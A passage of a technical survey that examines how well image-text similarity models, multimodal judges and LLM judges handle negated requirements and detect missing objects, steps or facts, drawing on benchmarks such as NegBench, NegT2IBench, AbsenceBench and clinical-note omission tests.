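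2. Place "no dog" as close as possible to every picture without a dog, and as far as possible from the dog. Because the vectors add up to zero, the best place is directly opposite the dog: t(no dog) = −i(dog).
3. Do the same for "no cat", and let each object's word and picture share a vector. The two minus signs cancel, so t(no dog) · t(no cat) = t(dog) · t(cat). The third condition requires the left side to be larger.

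With 11 objects, "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of −0.1, and so do "no dog" and "no cat". But "no dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of +0.1, so "no dog" is closer to "cat" than to "no cat".

#### Testing the assumptions

The three conditions don't contradict each other. The conflict comes from step 2, which fixes the position of "no dog" by one particular definition of "best". A space with one extra direction, shared by all negated texts, satisfies all three conditions:

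| | "dog" (1, 0, 0) | "cat" (0, 1, 0) | "no dog" (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | "no cat" (0, −0.71, 0.71) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of a dog (0.98, 0, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.14 |
| Picture of a cat (0, 0.98, 0.2) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −0.55 |

Every true text scores above every false one, and all three conditions are met. For the first, "no dog" has a cosine of −0.71 with "dog" and 0 with "cat". For the second, the dog picture scores −0.55 with "no dog" and 0 with "cat". For the third, "no dog" and "no cat" have a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for "dog" and "cat". The same construction works for more objects if the space has one more dimension than there are objects.

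The spatial conflict can be avoided in a similar way. It arises because the derivation makes "right half" the exact opposite of "left half". If each half and each arrangement instead gets its own direction, perpendicular to the others, picture 1 can resemble both of the other pictures. The proofs therefore show only that one natural way of placing the vectors fails, not that every way fails.

The third condition is also open to dispute, because an evaluator compares rules with pictures and doesn't need to compare "no dog" with "no cat". Without that condition, putting "no dog" opposite "dog" would be acceptable. The first condition is debatable too, since "dog" and "no dog" concern the same subject and a text search might reasonably place them together.

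A geometric limit remains. Strictly, "no dog" perfectly describes every picture without a dog, so it should score near 1 with all of them. Kang and colleagues deliberately left out this requirement. No vector can score near 1 with all these pictures while the pictures stay far apart. If "no dog" scored 0.9 with both a cat and a plane, the cat and plane pictures would have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. In the table above, a true "no dog" scores only 0.14 while a true "cat" scores 0.98, so using one pass mark for both affirmative and negated rules would leave little room for error.

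Experiments also suggest that current models perform well below any limit imposed by the geometry of their embeddings. Further training on negated captions raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%, even though CLIP still represented each image and each caption as a single vector. Kang and colleagues instead used a small network to score a grid of similarities between every word and every patch of the picture. This raised accuracy on the COCO questions only from 41.5% to 48.6%, while accuracy on one spatial test doubled. They attribute the smaller gain on negation to the gap between their template training captions and NegBench's natural wording.

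The argument applies only to models that compare a text and an image by taking the cosine between one vector for each. It doesn't cover a judge that processes the words of a question together with the parts of a picture.

### Rewards, quality metrics and filters

Developers use these scores to improve image generators. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP's cosine as a reward during training. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) steers generation towards a higher CLIPScore, a metric built on the same cosine. In the two-dimensional example, a generator asked for a picture with no dog would score 0.97 for drawing a dog and 0.50 for drawing a cat, so optimisation would push it towards drawing the dog. In practice, the size of this effect would depend on how many prompts contain negation.

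Combining several rewards may not help much. According to *ReCAST*, the popular rewards HPSv2 and PickScore also compute the cosine between one image vector and one text vector, though PickScore rescales it. Unlike plain CLIP, they are trained on human preferences, but all three could still make the same mistake on the same prompt.

Such scores agree poorly with human judgments when used as quality metrics. Elfatairy and colleagues compared six similarity and reward scores with human labels on 600 generated images, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best of the six reached 0.277, compared with 0.651 for a system of object detectors and geometric rules and 0.633 for the best multimodal judge. The images came from both affirmative and negated prompts, so negation may not explain the whole gap, but Elfatairy and colleagues conclude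 that these scores can't be used to tell whether a negated requirement holds.

A metric with this weakness can make a successful method look worse. *NEGATE* (2026), which aims to make video generators respect negation, computes CLIPScore on the full prompt, including the negated phrase, and treats a higher score as better alignment. A video that correctly leaves out the forbidden object could therefore score lower. *NEGATE* also measures each video's similarity to the negated concept alone, which doesn't require CLIP to interpret "no", and separately checks for the object.

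A filter can use the same approach by scoring pictures on "people" and removing the high scorers, instead of keeping pictures that score high on "a street with no people". CLIP is fairly good at this scoring. When Pokhrel and colleagues compared its scores with an object detector's labels, a picture containing an object scored higher for that object than a picture without it about 90% of the time. A programmer decides that a high score means rejection, as in the similarity formula Lou and colleagues used for text.

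Searches for missing safety equipment are especially prone to this error. Alhamoud and colleagues give the example of an inspector who looks for "construction sites with no barriers". A model that ignores "no" would rank sites with barriers first, and the inspector would see the dangerous ones last.

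## Do multimodal judges that answer questions handle negation better?

Multimodal judges handle negation much better than image-text matching models. But most still answer "is the bench non-wooden?" less accurately than "is the bench wooden?", and the negative wording makes many of them miss more violations.

A multimodal judge usually has three parts. An image encoder, often a version of CLIP's, turns the picture into vectors, roughly one for each patch. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes an answer.

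This design avoids the geometric problem that Kang and colleagues described, because a judge checking for "no dog" can look for a dog first and then apply the "no". However, it still has the language model's trouble with "not", and its training on pictures adds few examples of the word. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found "not" in only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, a typical model of this kind.

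### Negated questions about pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from seven families on 7,379 two-choice questions. GPT-4o made the questions by negating existing ones, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" The options were the real author and one other name, and the negation made the other name correct. These questions are fairer than "What is not the capital of Spain?" because exactly one of the two options is correct.

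Accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points on average. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89 right. They attributed nine of their 11 errors to missing specialist knowledge, two to faulty questions and none to misreading "not".

A score on a two-choice test is hard to interpret, because a model that ignores "not" still gets a question right if it would have got the original wrong. Let p be a model's accuracy on the original questions and q the share of negated questions in which it takes "not" into account. If the two are independent, then:

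accuracy on negated questions = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The last column of the table solves this for q.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Implied q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 30% |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58% |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 63% |
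| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a "hint" of a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions first falls with model size and then rises. They explain it by two abilities that improve at different rates, answering the original question and understanding negation. A medium-sized model answers the original question better than a small one, but if it still ignores "not", it gets the negated question wrong more often. This is consistent with the formula, in which a higher p lowers the score when q is below one half.

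That explanation doesn't fit the clearest dips, though. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed from Cambrian-8B to Cambrian-13B, so the larger model must have handled "not" worse. The same is true of the two LLaVA models. In four of the seven families, accuracy on negated questions rose with size.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt required them to answer immediately with a letter. But *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) reports that models that fail on negated visual questions still tend to respond as if the negation were absent.

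### Missing safeguards

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models a very different test in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*. They collected 12,118 pictures of hazardous scenes, each with a caption that describes only what is missing or inadequate. For example, the caption for a picture of a man using an angle grinder states that the grinder has no guard, he wears no face shield and there is no fire extinguisher nearby. The models had to write such captions for 1,800 test pictures.

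Software then split each caption into missing objects, relations and attributes and compared them with the reference caption. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the scoring accepted, and recall is the share of the reference items the model mentioned. The overall score, out of 100, gives half its weight to objects and a quarter each to relations and attributes.

| Model | Overall score | Precision (objects) | Recall (objects) |
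| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 91.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 84.4% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 92.3% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.5 | 92.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1 | 75.3% | 34.7% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the low recall to affirmation bias, a tendency to describe what is visible instead of working out what is absent. GPT-4o's result suggests a simpler reason, that the captioning task didn't direct the models to missing objects. GPT-4o mentioned only about a third of these objects in its captions, yet it had drafted the reference annotations, which people then reviewed, so it could evidently identify them when the task called for it. A rule such as "no grinding without a face shield" would also direct an evaluator to the missing object, so these scores probably understate how well the models would check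 a stated rule.

The precision figures may be too high. When a model named a hazard that was not in the reference, the scoring accepted it if another model judged that adding the item would make the scene safer. This check could accept a fire extinguisher as missing from a scene that already has one, because adding another would still make most scenes safer.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in older automatic metrics, which grade a caption by comparing it with a reference. Jiang and colleagues deleted the negations from the reference captions, so that "the man does not wear a face shield" became a claim that he wears one. SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in two captions, gave these reversed captions 94.6 out of 100, compared with 42.8 for the best genuine caption writer. The new score gave the reversed captions 0, as intended, but the evidence that it matches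 expert opinion comes from GPT-4o's ratings, not people's.

### Eight judges against human verdicts

NegT2IBench provides the most direct test of judges, because Elfatairy and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with people's. The benchmark's prompts ask image generators for objects with or without certain properties, such as "a non-wooden bench" or a backpack that is "not above the parking meter". For 600 of the resulting pictures, three annotators each answered a yes/no question about every object and every property or relation. The questions were always phrased positively, so for the non-wooden bench, the question was whether the bench was wooden, and the right answer was "no". A picture passed only if the majority gave the right answer to every question, and 34.3% of the pictures passed.

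Eight judges then assessed the same pictures in three ways:

- one question about whether the picture matched the whole prompt;
- the annotators' separate questions, all positive;
- the same separate questions, but with each negated requirement in negative form ("is the bench non-wooden?").

Because failing every picture would match the human verdict 65.7% of the time, Elfatairy and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

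kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With positive questions, the judge Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with the human verdict on 531 of the 600 pictures, or 88.5%. The judge passed 33.5% of the pictures and people passed 34.3%. If the two had passed pictures independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.335 × 0.343 + 0.665 × 0.657 = 55.2% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.885 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.743, compared with 0 for a judge that failed every picture.

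| Evaluator | Whole prompt | Positive questions | Negative questions | Change in wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 | −0.078 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 | −0.156 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 | −0.169 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 | 0.502 | −0.188 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.252 | 0.597 | 0.418 | −0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.443 | −0.085 |
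| VQAScore (11B) | 0.336 | 0.499 | 0.486 | −0.013 |
| mPLUG (0.6B) | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.101 | −0.059 |
| Object detectors and fixed rules | 0.720 | | | |
| One annotator against the other two | 0.656 | | | |

Every judge did worse on negative questions than on positive ones. On positive questions, the five best judges except InternVL3-8B agreed with the majority of the three annotators more closely than a single annotator agreed with the other two. This doesn't show that the judges are more reliable than people, because the majority of three annotators is a steadier target than the other two annotators' answers.

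Most of the judges outperformed the image-text matching models. On prompts with a single negated requirement, Kendall's τ with the human scores was between −0.22 and 0.21 for the six similarity and reward scores. Seven of the eight judges reached between 0.50 and 0.58, even though they too were asked only one question about the whole prompt. The eighth, mPLUG, scored 0.19.

### One question about everything

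Asking about the whole prompt lowered most judges' accuracy more than negative wording did. Four of the eight matched the human verdict less than 65.7% of the time, the rate they would have reached by marking every picture as a fail.

Negation probably isn't the main reason. For Qwen3-VL-32B, τ with the whole-prompt question was 0.57 on prompts with one negated requirement, 0.46 on prompts with one positive requirement, and 0.30 on prompts with two negated and two positive requirements. Each group has only 70 to 90 pictures, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the number of requirements matters more than whether they contain "not".

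*FINER*, a test of how models handle false details in long descriptions, found the same weakness. Each yes/no question was about a description with one wrong detail, so the right answer was always "no". InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% as the descriptions grew more detailed. A prohibition in the middle of a long list of requirements is this kind of detail.

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses a judging system that asks narrower questions. For one prompt, which describes a city park with "no trees, grass, children, or animals", a language model writes questions such as "Are there trees?" and "Is there grass?" A multimodal judge answers them and the language model compares the answers with the prompt, so the judge never has to interpret "no". On prompts that some generators satisfied and others didn't, this system agreed with people 67.4% of the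 time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, which asks about the whole prompt.

Three large judges averaged between 74.2% and 76.5% accuracy across the benchmark's 27 types of error, one of which is negation. These averages don't show how well the judges did on negation. Hayes and colleagues also found that showing a judge the original prompt lowered its accuracy on some types of error, as it became more inclined to confirm that the picture matched.

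### How much of the error is due to wording?

The drops in the NegT2IBench table understate the effect of negative wording, because most of the questions about each picture stayed the same. The next table covers only the roughly 520 negated requirements. In each cell, the first figure is for the positive question and the second is for the negative one.

| Judge | All errors | Missed violations | False alarms |
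| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.6% → 27.9% | 20.0% → 42.4% | 19.3% → 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.9% → 35.1% | 16.0% → 63.6% | 29.3% → 8.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 23.3% → 40.1% | 12.0% → 56.8% | 33.7% → 24.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 25.0% → 41.6% | 13.2% → 42.4% | 35.9% → 40.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.0% → 45.3% | 10.4% → 59.2% | 42.4% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% → 40.3% | 48.8% → 4.4% | 7.8% → 73.6% |

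For these six judges, switching from negative to positive questions would remove between 30% and 42% of the errors. The rest would remain.

False alarms fell in four of the six judges, which wouldn't happen if they were ignoring "non-" or "not". A judge that ignored the negation would give the same answer to both questions, so nearly all its correct verdicts would become wrong, and false alarms would rise along with missed violations.

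A tendency to answer "yes" explains this better. An unjustified "yes" to "is the bench wooden?" is a false alarm, whereas an unjustified "yes" to "is the bench non-wooden?" fails to flag a wooden bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead tends to answer "no", so the negative wording made it flag nearly three-quarters of the compliant cases.

Some of the errors on positive questions must come from the same habits. When a judge gives the same answer to both wordings, one answer must be wrong, and Qwen3-VL-32B did this for 22.5% of the negated requirements. Together with its error rates, this implies that it was wrong under both wordings about 12.5% of the time, under only the negative wording about 15.5%, and under only the positive wording about 7%. A judge that understood both questions but misperceived the bench would be wrong both times.

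Even those cases may not be failures of vision, because some pictures are ambiguous. A single annotator disagreed with the majority of the other two on 20% of the negated requirements, about as often as Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with the human majority on positive questions.

Human annotators agreed less on negated requirements. Elfatairy and colleagues take this as a sign that negation is harder for people too, but the annotators answered only positive questions. The comparison group also included questions about whether an object was present, which are usually easier than questions about its material or position.

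### Colours, materials and relations

The benchmark covers two kinds of property and four kinds of relation. The table gives Kendall's τ between the human scores and those of the best judge, the detector system and a single annotator.

| Type of requirement | Qwen3-VL-32B, positive | Qwen3-VL-32B, negative | Detectors and rules | One annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
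| Material | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Relative size | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| In front of or behind | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Left, right, above or below | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Near or far | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Each row is based on 100 pictures and has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so only the larger differences mean much. Judges agreed with people most on colour. Spatial relations were harder for the judges, but people also disagreed more with each other about them.

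Negative wording lowered scores most on relative size, where four of the six newer judges lost between 0.12 and 0.22. None of the six lost more than 0.09 on colour. The form of the negation may partly explain this gap, since the benchmark uses "non-red" for colours but "not bigger than" for sizes. Hasan and colleagues found a similar difference in text, where models did better with "incorrect" than with "not correct".

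### A scorer that reads no questions

The detector system answers no questions but does almost as well as the best judge. One program finds the objects and a second refines their outlines. For colour and material, SigLIP 2 compares a cut-out of the object with a fixed list of labels such as "wooden" and "metal". Another program estimates depth, and simple geometric rules decide the relations between objects. For instance, one object counts as bigger than another if it covers over 5% more of the picture. A positive requirement passes if its rule holds, and a negated one passes if the rule doesn't hold.

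SigLIP 2 is itself an image-text matching model, and its large version scored no better than chance on NegBench's captions. This doesn't hurt the system because it never gives SigLIP 2 a negated label. The whole system has 1.24 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the best judge.

Its kappa of 0.720 may be slightly inflated, because Elfatairy and colleagues tuned its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures. It also wrongly passed 46 pictures, compared with 32 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Part of the reason could be that when it can't tell which of two objects is in front, it reports no relation, so "not in front of" passes by default. In the full benchmark, 55.5% of the negated depth requirements that passed did so this way.

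Elfatairy and colleagues used the system to score 211,200 pictures from 11 image generators. Nine of the generators did worse on prompts with one negated requirement than on prompts with one positive requirement. FLUX.2-klein-9B had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. Hayes and colleagues found similar trouble using human graders, who judged that five generators succeeded on only 18% to 46% of negation prompts.

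The drop was largest for colour, where average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. The generators still took some account of the negation, because one that ignored "non-" would draw a red cup as often for "a non-red cup" as for "a red cup", and would pass at most about 15% of the time. The scoring rules also widen the gap for colour, because an object with two almost equally likely colours passes as either one but fails if the prompt rules out either.

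### What a larger judge improves

The benefit of size depended on the model family and the type of question. With positive questions, moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's kappa by 0.046, and moving from 8 to 38 billion raised InternVL3.5's by 0.005. With negative questions, the gains were 0.124 for Qwen3-VL and 0.024 for InternVL3.5. With a single question about the whole prompt, Qwen3-VL didn't improve, while InternVL3.5 rose from 0.353 to 0.484.

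The test included no closed models and took each verdict from the probability of an immediate answer, without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger judges that reason first may therefore be less sensitive to wording. But size alone did not help InternVL3.5. With negative questions, the 38-billion-parameter version missed 57% of violations, while the 8-billion-parameter version missed 42%.

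## Can evaluators confirm that something is absent?

Evaluators often fail to notice that something required is missing, even when the question contains no negation. They are better at spotting something that shouldn't be there, which is what enforcing most prohibitions involves. But they still have to search the whole record before passing a case.

### Forbidden acts and missing safeguards

Confirming that something is absent is a separate problem from understanding the word "not". The question "did the robot put the kettle on the stove?" avoids the effects of negative wording, but an evaluator can't justify answering "no" from any single frame of the video.

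*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a similar failure in mathematics. A system had to find every value of *a* that solved a problem, and it proposed only *a* = 2. A checker substituted 2, found that it worked and passed the answer. The full solution was 0 and 2, but the checker never tried 0 because the system hadn't proposed it. Similarly, an evaluator can be right about every moment it examines and still miss a violation in one it skipped.

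Other prohibitions require something to be present, such as "do not use the grinder without a guard". If the grinder is in use, seeing the guard in place shows compliance, and the evaluator has to confirm that the guard is absent to find a violation.

| Rule | What shows a violation | What shows compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not put the kettle on the stove | One clear view of the kettle on the stove | The whole video |
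| Do not use the grinder without a guard | A gap where the guard should be | One clear view of the guard in place |

An evaluator biased towards answering "yes, it is there" would therefore miss violations of the grinder rule but raise false alarms about the kettle. Most research on absence is about required things that are missing, so it applies more directly to rules like the grinder rule.

### Lines missing from a text

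*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub. A number sequence such as "117, 121, 125, 129" might become "117, 125, 129". A simple program could solve every case by comparing the two versions line by line.

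The table gives F1 scores for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |
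| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Fu and colleagues also ran the test with three models by inserting lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. With deletions, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code changes. The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect, because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem or in code.

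The proposed explanation is that attention heads match a "key" belonging to each piece of text, and a deleted line leaves no key to match. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader. Markers also aren't a usable remedy for evaluators, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

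A slightly newer model has nearly solved two of the three tasks. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a programming agent rebuild the benchmark and run it on Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% or 45% on code changes, depending on the prompt. It found at least 93% of the missing code lines but listed 13 or 26 lines per item when only about four were missing, so most of its errors were false alarms. These scores came after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and reran faulty ones, and the first full run scored much lower.

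The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, so it doesn't show how 2026 models perform.

An evaluator usually has no complete original to compare with. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems and asked four small models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. Passing some solutions with a missing step is defensible, because a reader can often fill in the step and the models weren't asked whether every step was there.

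### Parts missing from a photograph

Current multimodal models also overlook missing parts that people notice easily. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited one essential part out of an object in each of 452 photographs, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. For both the edited and original photographs, they asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

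Another test added a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. The report came either before the question or after the model's first answer. The last three columns show how often each model correctly answered "not visible" on the edited photographs.

| Model | Originals correct | No report | Report before question | Report after answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
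| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | | |

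The human figures slightly overstate human performance, because Luo and colleagues re-edited photographs that at least two of the three annotators had got wrong. Still, all nine models got 73 photographs wrong, and every model's errors were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see".

Naming the part in the question doesn't seem to be the main cause. When five of the models instead listed every part they could see, they ranked in the same order, and their corrected detection rates were within eight percentage points of their original ones. The models probably rely on which parts such an object normally has. If so, the results suggest that a judge may fail to notice when a guard or other safeguard is missing, but they don't show how often it would wrongly report a forbidden object that nobody expects in the scene.

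The detector report helped every model, and it had a larger effect when it came after the answer, but even then 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained. That version also asked the model to reconsider, which may explain part of the difference. All the reports were true, so the test doesn't show whether a false one would mislead the models.

Object detectors often report parts that are missing. OWLv2, the best of three detectors, still reported the missing part in 74.1% of the edited photographs. But detectors did well in Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark, where they mostly had to find whole objects.

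Luo and colleagues also examined the internal state of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered "not visible" on only 29% of the edited photographs. A simple classifier using that internal state distinguished edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did. The internal state may therefore have contained information about the absence that the model didn't use in its answers. But the classifier may instead have detected traces of the editing, since a classifier applied to an area far from the missing part did just as well as one applied to the part's location.

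### Facts missing from a clinical note

The most detailed test of judges concerns AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a judge given the transcript could find mistakes in the note. They used models to list the facts in each transcript and repair a note until it contained them. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main analysis used 293 copies with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 clean notes.

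The eight judge designs varied in whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, answered yes/no or gave a score, and was asked once or eight times. The paired score is the chance that a judge rates a flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge is given a single note without a clean version to compare it with. In that setting, the design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. Two yes/no designs caught 40% to 42% of omissions but also flagged 32% of clean notes.

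Fox and colleagues tried five types of remedy. None made single-note detection useful.

| Remedy | Effect on the paired score for omissions |
| --- | --- |
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +0.05 on average |
| Ask for a score instead of yes/no | +0.05 on average |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 on average |
| Tell the judge to report omissions | +0.05 |
| Let software optimise the prompt | No gain on new consultations |

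The fourth remedy was to change a judge's prompt, which stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help (0.518 before, 0.505 after). Replacing it with a positive instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556.

These judges all used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. A Gemini-family model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, though one design caught about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms. On a smaller set of notes, letting the GPT judge reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered facts also rose.

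Other studies found similar weaknesses. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judges did little or no better than chance at telling whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and found that models noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. They point out that a reviewer can challenge a wrong entry because it is written down, but has to think of a missing entry first.

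People may not share this imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors.

### Listing what should be there

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
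2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This procedure caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. When the model was given room to reason, a single prompt telling it to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note but returned only a score, whereas the longer procedure named the missing fact.

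The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. On the smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge the list raised its paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into a coverage score would lose much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions and the average caught 7.6%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends a similar rule, in which a missing safety-critical item caps the whole score however many minor items are present.

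The procedure resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the benchmark, which could have raised its score. But a separately written method that also checked individual facts reached a similar paired score, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Listing required facts also does little to reveal invented ones. The procedure's paired score on added and altered facts was only 0.66, so it needs a second judge for those.

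It also never caught an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note (0 of 57). Some of these passes are defensible, since a reader of the whole note could still find the fact.

The procedure did worse on real notes. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. Some flags in the second group may have been correct, because the earlier inspection that cleared those notes was less strict.

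The list can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that models without reasoning were much better at judging whether an item belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. Reasoning closed this gap for GPT-5.1 when a simple rule defined the set, such as "words with a double letter". But a policy that requires "all appropriate warnings" has no simple rule for which warnings are appropriate.

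### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 clinical notes lack an important fact, and that the first procedure performs as it did on the benchmark. It would flag about 74 of the 300 and 19 of the other 700, so about 80% of its flags would be correct. But 226 of the 907 notes that pass would still lack an important fact, so a pass lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25%.

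For a forbidden act, the evaluator has the advantage that a violation leaves something to find, provided the record is complete. The chance of catching it has three parts:

chance of catching a violation = chance that the record contains it × chance that the search reaches it × chance that the evaluator recognises it

If these are 95%, 90% and 90%, the evaluator catches 77% of violations. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 86%, because the evaluator can't recognise what it never examines. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a tool that looks for missing access checks in web applications, has this limitation. It first lists the application's routes (the addresses that users can request) and then has a language model examine each one. If the first stage misses a route, no later stage examines it.

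A more thorough search also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If an evaluator separately checks 200 actions in a compliant record, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has about an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

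## Can evaluators judge the spatial relations that many prohibitions name?

The strongest current models judge left and right correctly more than 90% of the time, but they judge distances less reliably. Many prohibitions depend on spatial judgements, for example "do not place the cup above the laptop", "stay out of the marked area" and "keep the blade away from the hand". An evaluator can find every object and apply "not" correctly, and still miss a violation because it misjudged where the objects were.

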